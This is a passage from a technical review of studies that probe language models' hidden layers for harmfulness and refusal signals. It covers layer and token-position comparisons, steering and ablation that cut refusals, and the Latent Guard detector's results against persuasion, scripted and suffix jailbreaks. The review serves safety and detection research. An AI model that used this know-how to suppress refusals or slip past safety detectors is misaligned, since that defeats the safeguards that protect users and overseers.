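In the self-harm study, probes did best at the last or second-last layer in all four models. Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, also found higher accuracy in later layers of two instruction-tuned Qwen models, though the trend was borderline in one. However, while developing SIREN, a detector that combines many layers, Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Safety From Within* that the middle layers of Qwen3-4B beat the last layer, peaking near 79% F1. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, sought a warning signal for use during further training. Their probes reached an AUROC of about 0.9 in both early and final layers.

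Two more studies used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active for any given text. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, found that safe and unsafe examples separated best in the middle-to-deep layers of Gemma-2-2B. Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, found that most of the peaks in separation were in the last third of the layers in three larger models.

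In the table, depth 1.00 is the last hidden layer, whichever way the original study numbered its layers.

| Study | Model (hidden layers) | Token position | Data | Measure | Highest at depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | Five models, 3B–8B (28–36) | Final input token | Harmful and benign inputs | AUROC | About 0.9 both early and late |
| Jiao and colleagues | Qwen3-4B (36) | Average of all tokens | Seven sets of requests and replies | Macro F1 | Middle layers |
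| Wang, Ma and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B (26) | – | Safe and unsafe replies | Visible separation in plots | 0.62–0.92 |
| Upadhyaya and Sikdar | Llama-3.1-8B (32) | Last prompt token | TechHazardQA, eight languages | Mutual information, harm features | 0.63–1.00 |
| Upadhyaya and Sikdar | Qwen2.5-7B (28) | Last prompt token | As above | As above | 0.79–0.96 |
| Upadhyaya and Sikdar | Gemma-2-9B (42) | Last prompt token | As above | As above | 0.69–0.98 |
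| Uehara and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B-Instruct (32) | Last token | BeaverTails, 14 types of harm | Accuracy | 0.94 |
| Mohammad and Bayazıt | Llama-3.1-8B (32) | Last token | WildGuardMix | Projection on harm direction | Late layers |
| Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros | Four models, 0.6B–4B (16–34) | Last token | Two sets of social-media posts | AUROC | 0.96–1.00 |

The self-harm study places the peak at 93 to 97% of depth. This looks inconsistent with its list of best layers, which are all last or second-last. The figures agree if the percentages count layers from 0, since the last of 16 layers is then layer 15, at 94%.

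### What the probes had to tell apart

The studies use "safety" and "harm" for several different distinctions. Upadhyaya and Sikdar had three models answer potentially harmful or unethical questions about technology, and a panel of language models judged whether each answer was harmful. They looked for features in the prompt's last hidden state that predicted this judgment. Almost no early-layer feature predicted it in any of the three models or eight languages.

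Early layers may still contain information about harmful requests. The features were used to predict whether the model would go along with a question, and nearly all the questions were dubious, so detecting that a question was dubious would not help much. Whether the model goes along with it presumably depends on a good deal of later processing, including whatever leads to a refusal.

Goel and colleagues describe their probe's output as the probability that an input will lead to a harmful response, but they trained the probe on samples labelled harmful or benign. If the benign samples were ordinary requests, the probe could tell many of them from the harmful ones by wording alone. This would explain why it did so well even on early layers.

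The self-harm study used posts rather than requests to the model. A post about suicidal thoughts calls for help, so a model might represent it quite differently from a request for dangerous instructions. The probes' mistakes suggest that the task required more than recognising the topic. They missed posts that used metaphors or mentioned self-harm in news and legal contexts, and they gave false alarms for mental health campaigns and descriptions of someone else's crisis. Classifying such posts correctly requires combining information from the whole post, which could favour later layers. The study did not include a baseline that used only word counts, so some of the probes' score may come from words such as "suicidal".

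Switching datasets changed the self-harm scores considerably but moved the best layer by at most one. AUROC was 0.70 to 0.82 on the first dataset and 0.92 to 0.97 on the second. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros think figurative language made the posts in the first dataset harder to classify. In the hard-negative study, however, the best layer came much later when the harmless prompts resembled the harmful ones. The best layer for one set of harmless examples therefore may not be the best for another.

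Jiao and colleagues averaged their scores over seven benchmarks, some made up of user requests and some of model replies. This average could peak in the middle layers even if the scores for requests and replies peak at different layers.

### Averaging all tokens or reading the last one

The token position affects the early part of a profile most. Jiao and colleagues averaged the states of all tokens, which includes every word of the text from the embedding layer onwards. When researchers read only the last token, information about earlier words has to reach it through attention. An averaged profile should therefore start fairly high, while a last-token profile should start low and climb.

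This fits the contrast between Jiao and colleagues' peak in the middle layers and the late-layer peak for self-harm. It cannot be the whole explanation, because Goel and colleagues also read the final input token and could still detect harmfulness well in early layers. A few layers of attention may be enough to carry information about alarming words to the end of the prompt.

Mohammad and Bayazıt compared token positions in a classifier that combines projections from all layers. On Llama-3.1-8B, it reached an F1 of 86.3 with the last token, 84.1 with the average of all tokens and 80.6 with the first token. The first-token result is hard to understand because, under causal attention, that token's state contains nothing about the tokens after it. If the first token belongs to the chat template, its state is the same for every prompt and cannot separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. If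 it is the first word of the request, that word alone would have to account for an F1 above 80.

Random directions also scored surprisingly high in this study, at 77.2. Two of its eight benchmarks, HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, consist of harmful prompts, so a classifier that flags almost everything can score well on them. Whatever the cause, the differences between scores are easier to interpret than the scores themselves.

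### A harm signal that rises with depth

Mohammad and Bayazıt, in a workshop paper, propose that the shape of the whole profile carries information about a prompt. They find a separate harm direction $v^{\ell}$ for each layer and measure how closely the last token's state points along it:

$$p_{\ell}=\frac{h^{\ell}}{\lVert h^{\ell}\rVert}\cdot\frac{v^{\ell}}{\lVert v^{\ell}\rVert}$$

The value is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the value for harmful prompts is near zero in roughly the first eight layers, rises through the middle layers and typically ends at 0.4 or more. For harmless prompts, it stays flat or fluctuates. Mohammad and Bayazıt call this pattern harmfulness propagation dynamics, and they found it in four model families.

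The rise they describe as monotonic is in averages over many prompts. When they measured individual prompts in Llama, the projection increased in 83% of steps from one layer to the next for jailbreak prompts, 79% for direct harmful requests and 49% for harmless ones.

Harmfulness can become harder to read even as the projection rises. Suppose that at an early layer the projection averages 0.05 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones, with a standard deviation of 0.01 in both classes. The averages are five standard deviations apart, so a probe can separate the classes almost perfectly. If at a later layer the harmful average reaches 0.4, the harmless average stays at 0 and the standard deviation grows to 0.2, the averages are only two standard deviations apart. A probe then separates the classes less well, even though the signal is a larger part of the hidden state.

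Mohammad and Bayazıt's results from comparing layers fall between these cases. The table gives F1 scores for classifiers that use different parts of the network.

| Layers used | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 80.4 | 79.9 | 83.2 |
| Middle third | 84.2 | 84.7 | 87.1 |
| Last third | 84.9 | 83.8 | 88.0 |
| Best single layer | 85.5 | 85.0 | 88.5 |
| All layers | 86.3 | 86.3 | 89.3 |

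F1 rises by about four to five points from the first third of the hidden layers to the middle third. It then changes by less than one point in the last third, and in Mistral it falls. The projection, however, keeps growing there.

Mohammad and Bayazıt also record the layer at which a prompt's projection first exceeds a threshold. In Llama this happens at layer 7.4 on average for jailbreak prompts, 9.1 for violence, 14.2 for direct harmful requests and 19.4 for social stereotypes. They argue that the intent of jailbreak prompts is hidden at first and emerges gradually, which produces the rising curve. But the early crossing does not fit this explanation well, since a concealed request should take longer to detect than an open one.

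The argument also seems to rest on a confusion between word order and layer order. At the last token, every layer can draw on the whole prompt, so a purpose that becomes clear only in the prompt's final sentence won't necessarily show up in a later layer. Jailbreak prompts often have a recognisable style, such as an elaborate role-play, and the early crossing might reflect this style instead of the harmful intent.

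To test whether the direction affects behaviour, Mohammad and Bayazıt removed it from the hidden state at a single layer, $\tilde h=h-(h\cdot v)v$ with $v$ of length one, and counted refusals on 200 jailbreak prompts. At the layer where the projection rose fastest, typically between 14 and 18, refusals fell from 94.5% to 61% in Llama and from 93% to 58.5% in OLMo2. Removing the direction at layer 4 or layer 30 lowered refusals by only 2.5 to 6.5 points, even though the projection is high at layer 30. They did not compare the direction with random ones, so the experiment is only moderate evidence that this direction in particular matters.

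### How the measure can move the peak

In one case from the self-harm study, the layer that best separates the two classes depends on the measure. On the second dataset, the logistic probe for Llama-3.2-3B kept improving until layer 27 of 28. Using the same posts and token position, Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros also measured the gap between the two classes along the difference-of-means direction, in standard deviations (Cohen's $d$). This gap peaked at 2.20 at layer 14, halfway through the model, and was 2.08 at layer 27.

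The two measures also give different pictures of Gemma-3-4B, which had the highest AUROC of the four models on the first dataset and nearly the highest on the second, but the smallest gap along the difference-of-means direction on both. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros suggest that Gemma spreads the signal over many dimensions, which a logistic probe can combine. Large variation within each class along the difference of means, as in the two-number example above, would give the same result.

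F1 and AUROC are also hard to compare directly, because F1 depends on the threshold at which the probe flags an item and AUROC does not. F1 combines the share of flagged items that are harmful with the share of harmful items that the probe flags, and macro F1 averages F1 over the harmful and harmless classes. If both classes are equally large and their scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.9 corresponds to a macro F1 of about 82%. Jiao and colleagues' peak near 79% and Goel and colleagues' 0.9 may therefore reflect fairly similar degrees of separation.

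Wang, Ma and colleagues judged separation by eye from plots made with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the data vary most and does not use the labels. In Gemma-2-2B, counting layers from 0, safe and unsafe examples overlapped in layers 0 to 6, began to diverge in layers 7 to 14, separated almost completely in layers 15 to 23 and overlapped more again in the last two. Such a plot can miss a clear difference between safe and unsafe examples if that difference lies along a direction with little overall variation, so the overlap in early layers is weak evidence that a probe would fail there.

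The study's training experiment also showed much smaller differences between layers than its plots did. Wang, Ma and colleagues started safety training from safety-related features taken from particular layers, and a language model then rated the harmfulness of the replies from 1 to 5. The average rating was 1.27 with features from layer 5, 1.22 with layer 15 and 1.21 with layer 20, compared with 1.56 for ordinary training from a random starting point. Layer 5 thus provided most of the benefit, although the plots showed little separation there. The experiment measures how well features work as a starting point for training, so it is only indirect evidence of which layer is best for reading harmfulness.

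### Sharp peaks and flat curves

The position of a peak matters more when the peak rises further above the other layers. Uehara and colleagues measured the differences between layers for 14 types of harm in BeaverTails, a collection of questions and answers. Their classifier places two planes in the space of hidden states and counts a state as safe only if it lies on the safe side of both. Accuracy varied by about 3 percentage points across the layers of a model and by about 8 between models.

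The score therefore depended more on the model than on the layer. This result comes from one dataset, with training and test examples from the same source, and a few models of 1.5 to 20 billion parameters. Harder harmless examples might well produce larger differences between layers. Still, finding that layer 30 of 32 is best matters less if layer 20 does nearly as well. Uehara and colleagues used layer 32 for their main experiments on Qwen3.5-9B, partly because they had started with it before they finished comparing layers.

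In Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, accuracy almost always rose with depth, though only slightly (the rank correlation between the two was 0.93). The correlation was 0.66 in Qwen3.5-9B-Instruct and −0.21 in its base version. Uehara and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning moves safety information towards later layers. This is possible, but the difference between the two Qwen3.5 correlations could be chance, because their 95% confidence intervals overlap widely (−0.05 to 0.93 and −0.79 to 0.56).

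Sampling error also makes it doubtful exactly which layer scores best. On the first self-harm dataset, the standard deviation across the five test parts was 0.04 to 0.05 in three of the four models, so two layers whose averages differ by 0.01 are practically tied. Reporting the whole range of layers that score close to the best one would be more informative.

Model size does not explain well where the peaks lie. On self-harm, Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B, the smaller Qwen and the larger Gemma all peaked at or next to the last layer. Jiao and colleagues found a middle-layer peak in a model with 4 billion parameters, about the same size as that Gemma. A proper test would compare several sizes from one family using the same data, position and measure, and would preferably include much larger models.

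Even if all layers score about the same, they may contain different information. Jiao and colleagues gained about 8 points over the single-layer probes by combining selected numbers from every layer. But their combined classifier was a small neural network and the single-layer probes were linear, so some of the gain may come from the stronger classifier. In Mohammad and Bayazıt's study, using all layers added only 0.8 to 1.3 points over the best single layer.

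### Why a direction found at one depth may fail at another

A harm direction found at layer 9 may not work as well at layer 20. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros compared the self-harm directions from all pairs of layers by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The average cosine was 0.76 to 0.92 between neighbouring layers, but only 0.14 to 0.38 between the first and last thirds of a network.

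The residual connections suggest one way this can happen. Suppose early layers create a difference of (1, 0) between the average self-harm post and the average control post. Later layers keep this difference and add another, (0, 3). The total difference is now (1, 3), which has a length of about 3.16 and a cosine of 0.32 with the original direction. The early difference is still present in full, but only 1 of the 3.16 units that now separate the classes lies along the original direction. If the states have also become more variable along that direction, a probe that uses it will do badly.

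Later layers can also cancel an early signal or write it in another direction, and the cosine alone cannot distinguish these possibilities. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros call the directions from early and late layers nearly orthogonal and conclude that an early direction does not transfer. Their conclusion is plausible, but the cosines do not measure how well an early direction classifies late states. Two random directions in a space of 2,560 dimensions typically have a cosine with a magnitude of about 0.02, so even 0.14 is unlikely to be chance, and some of the early direction remains.

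A probe trained at one layer can fail at another even if the direction that represents harmfulness is the same in both. Its threshold depends on the size and average of the hidden states, and both can change from layer to layer. A probe trained at layer 9 might then flag every prompt at layer 20, or none. Most studies therefore fit a new probe at every layer.

Mohammad and Bayazıt report cosines above 0.97 between harm directions from the same layer, fitted on different random selections of the training prompts. This suggests that a layer's direction does not depend much on the particular prompts chosen, though the selections shared most of their prompts. It does not show that the direction stays the same across layers, so it does not contradict the self-harm result.

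### The usual account of early, middle and late layers

Papers on safety probes often explain why their results vary across layers by pointing to the layers' general functions. Jiao and colleagues, for example, propose that early layers process words and grammar, middle layers build up abstract meaning, including harmfulness and malicious intent, and final layers use this to predict the next token. If so, harmfulness should be easiest to read from the middle layers.

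Mohammad and Bayazıt instead place syntax in early layers, semantics in middle layers, and pragmatics (what the speaker is trying to achieve) in late layers. On this view, the harmfulness signal should keep getting stronger towards the last layer. The two versions predict different curves, so an explanation that refers only to "early, middle and late" layers can fit almost any result.

Two of the studies behind this account examined BERT, an older Transformer that predicts missing words from the text on both sides. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) found that information about parts of speech tended to appear in earlier layers than information about which phrases refer to the same thing. *What Does BERT Learn about the Structure of Language?* (Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah, 2019) found surface features in the early layers, syntax in the middle layers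 and meaning in the late layers. These results may not hold for the last layers of a decoder-only chat model, where the model has to produce the next token.

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2021) studied the MLPs of a model that predicts the next token. They found that lower layers tended to respond to shallow patterns in the text and upper layers to more semantic ones. This supports the idea that representations move gradually from word forms to meaning, but does not show at which layer a model represents a request as harmful.

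The safety profiles test only a small part of this account. It is compatible with a high score in an early layer, because alarming words can be enough to identify many harmful prompts. It is also compatible with a lower score in the last layer, but that score does not show that next-token prediction caused the drop. To test the order directly, researchers could train probes for word identity, topic, harmfulness and the next token on the same hidden states. The harmfulness probe would need harmful and harmless prompts with similar wording. The hard-negative study comes closest, but its scores were too close to perfect to locate the best layer exactly.

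Comparing languages also helps locate where models represent harmfulness, because a feature that responds to harmful meaning in both German and Chinese cannot depend on the words of one language alone. Upadhyaya and Sikdar compared the five strongest safety features for each pair of languages, measuring overlap as the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features across both lists. The overlap was below 0.1 in the early layers of all three models. In Gemma's middle layers, it reached 0.43 between German and Chinese for features that predicted harmless replies.

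This fits the idea that middle layers represent meaning in a more language-independent way. But Qwen had its highest overlap in late layers, with 0.60 between Indonesian and Vietnamese. The low overlap in early layers is also limited evidence, because hardly any feature there predicted the label and the five "strongest" may have been nearly random.

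## Harmfulness and refusal at different token positions

Every hidden layer produces one state per token, so identifying a hidden state requires both a layer and a token position. In a study released in July 2025 and revised in July 2026, Zhao, Huang and colleagues compared the last instruction token with the final prompt position in 7- and 8-billion-parameter chat models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 families. At the last instruction token, hidden states grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, but at the final prompt position, a few template tokens later, they grouped mainly by whether the model refused.

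The comparison grew out of the observation that the models refused far fewer harmful requests when the chat template tokens after the request were missing. The last instruction token already has access to the whole request, so some of the processing that leads to refusal seems to happen at the template tokens after it.

### Separating harmfulness from refusal with the model's mistakes

An aligned model refuses most harmful requests and answers most harmless ones, so a difference between the two groups of prompts could reflect harmfulness, refusal or both. To separate them, researchers need harmful requests that the model answers and harmless requests that it refuses.

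Zhao and colleagues first averaged the hidden states of refused harmful prompts and of accepted harmless prompts, which gave two centres for each layer and position. They then scored the state $h$ of any other prompt by its cosine with each centre:

$$s^{\ell}(h)=\cos\big(h,\mu^{\ell}_{\text{refused harmful}}\big)-\cos\big(h,\mu^{\ell}_{\text{accepted harmless}}\big)$$

If the centre of the refused harmful prompts is (1, 2) and the other centre is (2, 1), a state of (1, 3) has cosines of 0.99 and 0.71 with them. Its score is the difference, 0.28. A positive score means the state is closer to the refused harmful prompts. The two explanations predict opposite signs for the mistakes.

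| Prompts | Main sources | Score if states group by harmfulness | Score if states group by refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused harmful | AdvBench, JailbreakBench | Positive | Positive |
| Accepted harmless | Alpaca, XSTest | Negative | Negative |
| Accepted harmful | AdvBench, JailbreakBench, SorryBench | Positive | Negative |
| Refused harmless | XSTest | Negative | Positive |

The mistakes matched the harmfulness column at the last instruction token and the refusal column at the final prompt position. The grouping by refusal appeared in early layers of Llama 3 and Qwen2 but only in late layers of Llama 2. Zhao and colleagues also scored the two tokens before the last instruction token and all the template tokens after it, averaging over layers 9 to 20. The last instruction token was the only one where both kinds of mistakes had the signs expected from grouping by harmfulness in all three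 models.

The sources of the prompts could also explain part of this result. The refused harmless prompts came from XSTest, as did some of the accepted harmless prompts used to compute the centre they were close to. The accepted and refused harmful prompts also shared sources. If the hidden states mostly reflected a prompt's source, they would form the same groups at the last instruction token, but this would not explain why the grouping changes a few tokens later.

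The harmful prompts probably differed between positions too. For the last instruction token, a prompt counted as accepted if the model answered it without the closing template tokens, which happened much more often than with them. For the final prompt position, the researchers needed SorryBench to find enough accepted prompts, because the models refused nearly everything in AdvBench and JailbreakBench.

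Zhao and colleagues also computed both scores for the same prompts, which avoids this second problem. They measured harmfulness at the last instruction token and refusal at the final prompt position, and averaged each score over all layers. In Llama 2, the harmless prompts that the model refused had clearly negative harmfulness scores, while many of the harmful prompts that it answered had positive ones.

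### Steering with each direction

The harmfulness direction is the difference between the average states of harmful and harmless prompts at the last instruction token. The refusal direction is the difference between the average states of refused and accepted prompts at the final prompt position.

Zhao and colleagues added one direction at a time, at a single layer, to the states of harmless requests. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction worked best at layer 9, where the model refused 94% of the requests, and the refusal direction worked best at layer 11, where it refused 100%. In Llama 2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals than the refusal direction, with its largest effect around layer 9 in Llama 2 and layer 13 in Qwen2. Zhao and colleagues speculate that the models base refusal on the harmfulness signal, but that it is not always enough.

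A reply counted as a refusal if it contained a stock refusal phrase, which is a reasonable test for these three models. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found such phrases less reliable for models that reason at length before answering, so repeating the experiment on those models would require another way to identify refusals.

In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.1. For comparison, the states of refused requests had an average cosine similarity of 0.57 with the refusal direction, and those of accepted requests averaged −0.14. The two directions are therefore quite different, but since both cause refusals, the harmfulness direction might still be little more than a weak or noisy version of the refusal direction.

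### A question that reverses the expected answer

To rule this out, Zhao and colleagues appended a question to each request, asking whether the prompt could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. This reverses the usual pattern, because a harmful request should now get the word that sounds willing and a harmless one the word that sounds like a refusal.

Adding a direction that represents harmfulness should now push the answer towards "Certainly", whereas adding one that promotes refusal words should push it towards "No". Subtracting either direction should have the opposite effect. The table compares these predictions with the results for Qwen2.

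| Request | Steering | Answer if the direction represents harmfulness | Answer if it promotes refusal words | Tendency in Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Add harmfulness direction | Certainly | No | Certainly |
| Harmful | Subtract harmfulness direction | No | Certainly | No |
| Harmless | Add refusal direction | Certainly | No | No |
| Harmful | Subtract refusal direction | No | Certainly | Certainly |
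| Harmless | Subtract refusal direction | No | Certainly | Certainly |

The harmfulness direction behaved as a harmfulness signal should, and the refusal direction behaved like a push towards refusal words. They changed the answer in different ways, so they are not the same signal at different strengths. The last row shows that the refusal direction does have an effect, which the two rows above it cannot show because the model kept its original answer in both. The results were similar in Llama 3 and with other wordings of the question.

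### Whether the question isolates a judgement of harm

The harmfulness direction makes the models say "Certainly", but it also makes them refuse ordinary requests, so it is unlikely to be only a cue for that word. A simpler explanation for both effects is that the later layers process the steered request much as they would a harmful one.

This doesn't require an abstract concept of harm at the steered layer, though. The direction might add traces of violence or crime to the representation of the request, and later layers might then classify the request as harmful. Zhao and colleagues' results by category give some support to this explanation. The harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those of other categories, compared with 0.89 for the refusal directions.

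They then subtracted harmfulness directions for different categories of harm from hateful and violent requests in Qwen2 and counted how often the model answered "No". It did so every time with the direction from the same category or the one for adult content, but only 32% of the time with the direction for political campaigning. The average over all categories was 52%. The harmfulness direction therefore seems to combine several partly overlapping signals for particular kinds of harm.

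The evidence about the refusal direction is harder to interpret, because a model that says "No" to the added question is answering it rather than declining to help. Zhao and colleagues have explained that "refusal rate" in this test means the rate of "No" answers, and that they named the direction for its effect on the output. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) uses a similar shortcut, measuring refusal from the first word of the reply, with "No" counted as a sign of refusal and "Certainly" as a sign of compliance.

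A direction can represent little more than an opening phrase. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) took the direction from a probe for replies in which Qwen3-1.7B admits that it doesn't know something, passed it through the prediction layer, and got mostly words that open a refusal. That direction concerns missing knowledge rather than safety, but the direction for safety refusals might also represent mostly an opening phrase. It would still differ from the harmfulness direction, but it might not represent a decision to decline.

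All published versions of the question use "Certainly" for harmful and "No" for harmless. Swapping the words would show whether the harmfulness direction follows the meaning of the answer. Neutral labels, such as the A and B that David and Fomin used with their probes, would show whether the refusal direction has any effect when neither answer sounds like a refusal.

Zhao and colleagues applied the harmfulness direction only at the tokens before the added question. They applied the refusal direction at every token, including the template tokens, because it had almost no effect on Qwen2 when they applied it only before the question.

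This difference makes the result for the harmfulness direction more convincing. That direction is not added at the final prompt position, so it can't directly promote an answer word there and can affect the answer only through the request. The refusal direction is added at that position, which may be why it affects the choice of word. Adding both directions only before the question is a fairer comparison, and in that test the harmfulness direction changed the answers while the refusal direction hardly did. However, the refusal direction comes from template tokens, and such a direction may not work at the tokens of a request, whatever it represents.

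### The final token of the request

A harmfulness direction can also depend on punctuation. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) computed this direction for models from 75 pretraining runs, all with 1 billion parameters and the same kind of safety training. Like Zhao and colleagues, they read the last instruction token. Their harmful prompts came from AdvBench and two other collections, and their harmless prompts came from Alpaca.

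In 71 of the 75 runs, the identity of a test prompt's final token explained 97% to 99% of the variation in how far the prompt's state lay along the direction. This is probably because 84% of the harmful prompts used to compute the direction ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones. In the other four runs, the final token explained only 3% to 5% of the variation, and it is unclear what the direction represents there.

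Zhao and colleagues also used AdvBench and Alpaca, so their harmfulness scores may partly depend on how a request ends. But their models are seven or eight times as large, and nobody has shown that the final token dominates in them to the same extent. The results from the inverted question are also hard to explain by punctuation, since a signal for a missing full stop should not lead a model to answer that a harmless request could cause harm.

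The direction in the small models also reflected more than punctuation. Chang and colleagues removed the average effect of each final token and compared models from different pretraining runs on the same data. In the data sets where the final token had dominated in every run, the remaining harmfulness scores still correlated at 0.74 on average, about as well as the refusal scores did. A study of the last instruction token could avoid the problem by ending all its prompts with the same punctuation mark.

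### Later evidence on refusal at the template tokens

*Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) supports the idea that the template tokens are important for refusal. It added each model's refusal direction at only two token positions, at the boundary between prompt and reply, which left the states of the user's words unchanged. In all eight models this raised refusal of the original texts, by 0.04 to 0.39, while random directions of the same length changed it by at most 0.02.

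*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examines the template token where four models move from the prompt to the reply. The effective number of dimensions along which hidden states vary was between 8 and 15 at this token, compared with more than 33 at the tokens of the text itself in the three models with published figures. Part of this difference is expected, since the template token is the same for every prompt.

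The same study tested what refusal depends on in OLMo-3-7B by swapping parts of the hidden states between the two requests in each of 42 matched pairs. Swapping a single harm direction affected refusal about as much as swapping a wider set of directions for moral content, whereas the model's moral judgements changed more as the set grew. This fits Zhao and colleagues' suggestion that refusal draws on a separate harmfulness signal. However, about three-quarters of the input to refusal lay outside all of these directions, and the pattern did not hold in Llama-3.1-8B, where refusal depended on moral content more broadly.

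Zhao and colleagues found that wrongly refused harmless prompts group with refused harmful prompts at the final prompt position. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) seems to conflict with this finding. It computed a refusal direction at layer 11 from refused harmful prompts and found that wrongly refused harmless prompts overlapped with the prompts that the model answered. Differences in the model, token position or kind of over-refused prompt could explain the disagreement.

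### How the two directions change with depth

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The harmfulness and refusal directions were most similar around layer 12 of 32 and diverged in layers 20 to 28. Whether the two directions are separate therefore depends on the layer as well as the token position.

Layer 12 is close to where Zhao and colleagues got their best steering results in the older Llama 3. If the two directions overlap there in that model as well, the harmfulness direction at layer 9 would contain some of the refusal direction. This might explain why that harmfulness direction caused 94% refusals in Llama 3 but far fewer in Llama 2 and Qwen2. The overlap would not explain the opposite answers to the inverted question.

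Qwen2.5-7B had no such peak in the middle, and the cosine between the directions stayed between 0.05 and 0.17 through most of the network. Yet Chua and colleagues, who compare five model families, describe the directions in Qwen and Mistral as more entangled than those in Llama and Gemma, which is hard to reconcile with the low cosines. Their comparison is best taken as a partial replication, in which the separation on the prompt side varies between families.

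They also averaged the states of the first 32 tokens of the reply, a third kind of position that matters for jailbreak prompts. At layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B, successful role-play prompts had a strong harmfulness signal but a weak refusal signal before the reply began. Harmful requests disguised as programming tasks had neither signal at that point, but a moderate harmfulness signal appeared once the model was writing the reply, which a detector that reads only the prompt would miss.

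Zhao and colleagues had found similarly varied results. Many of their jailbreak prompts lowered the refusal score. The harmfulness score stayed high in some of these cases, but persuasive rewording sometimes made it negative too. The rewritten prompts in Chua and colleagues' study also had a negative harmfulness signal, but their refusal signal was positive. The model still answered them, so a positive refusal signal at one late layer does not guarantee a refusal.

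*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of requests written in code or cipher, points out that a prompt format can damage either the harmfulness representation or only the process that turns it into a refusal. Repairing the representation calls for more or better safety data, and repairing the process calls for linking the two better. Refusal rates cannot distinguish these problems, and the researchers withdrew their attempt to do so with a probe because it was unreliable.

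### One refusal direction or several

Most research on the geometry of refusal is instead about how many directions in hidden-state space control it. As *Minionese* (2026) summarises this work, Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction mediates refusal, meaning that changes along it can suppress or induce refusals. In 2025, Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions with this effect, arranged in cones.

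*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 refusal directions in Qwen, Llama 3 and Gemma 2. Individual directions transferred poorly to other kinds of refusal, but a direction from mixed data worked broadly, which suggests that the directions share a common core. Steering towards refusal increased correct refusals and over-refusals together, much as a single control would.

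Steering can show that a direction mediates refusal, but not what the direction represents. Adding the harmfulness direction in Llama 3 makes the model refuse, so it would count as a refusal direction if steering were the only test. Some of the several directions could therefore represent reasons for refusing, such as the harmfulness of a request, and others the refusal itself. The single direction from 2024 came from the template tokens after the request, where Zhao and colleagues found mostly a refusal signal.

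Some safety tools still don't distinguish harmfulness from refusal. *Reactivating Alignment* (2026), a defence against jailbreak prompts, scores harmfulness by how far a hidden state lies along the refusal direction. If Zhao and colleagues are right, this score can be low for a harmful jailbreak prompt that weakens only the refusal signal. To try to avoid this problem, the defence scores selected parts of the text instead of the whole prompt.

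### Latent Guard and the fine-tuning test

Zhao and colleagues built a detector, Latent Guard, on the harmfulness score instead. The detector averages $s^{\ell}$ over all layers at the last instruction token, using centres from 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, and flags a request if the average is positive. The model computes these hidden states anyway, so the detector adds almost no computation. Zhao and colleagues compared it with Llama Guard 3, a separate 8-billion-parameter model trained to classify unsafe text. Each cell gives the percentage of prompts that Latent Guard classified correctly, then the percentage for Llama Guard 3.

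| Test prompts | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak with added suffix | 100 / 100 | 91.0 / 99.2 | 100 / 97.8 |
| Jailbreak by persuasion | 41.6 / 0 | 65.0 / 6.8 | 75.0 / 17.8 |
| Jailbreak with prepared script | 100 / 76.0 | 100 / 50.0 | 53.5 / 91.4 |
| Refused harmless | 100 / 84.4 | 78.5 / 50.0 | 91.6 / 50.0 |
| Accepted harmful | 93.9 / 45.5 | 59.3 / 37.3 | 54.6 / 59.4 |

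Latent Guard did better in most of these tests, especially on persuasive prompts and on harmless requests that the models had refused. But it missed many prompts, including nearly half of the successful scripted jailbreaks in Qwen2. Some of the training and test prompts came from the same collections, which may have helped it.

It did much worse on less familiar data. In ToxicChat, a set of real user messages, the Qwen2 and Llama 3 versions detected 34.0% and 31.7% of the unsafe messages, compared with 47.2% for Llama Guard 3. The Llama 2 version detected 72.7%, but it also flagged about 65% of the safe messages. The Qwen2 and Llama 3 versions detected between 20% and 53% of the harmful texts in each of eight categories from OpenAI's moderation dataset. An openly antisemitic passage was among the hateful texts that the Qwen2 version rated least harmful.

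Adding a small number of examples from each category, such as 50 for sexual content, raised detection with those two models to between 83% and 96%. These figures cover only harmful text, so they do not show whether false alarms also increased. Zhao and colleagues attribute the earlier failures to a training set that covers few kinds of harm. They also note that many of the moderation texts are not clear instructions, and that the final token of a comment may summarise it less well than the final token of a request.

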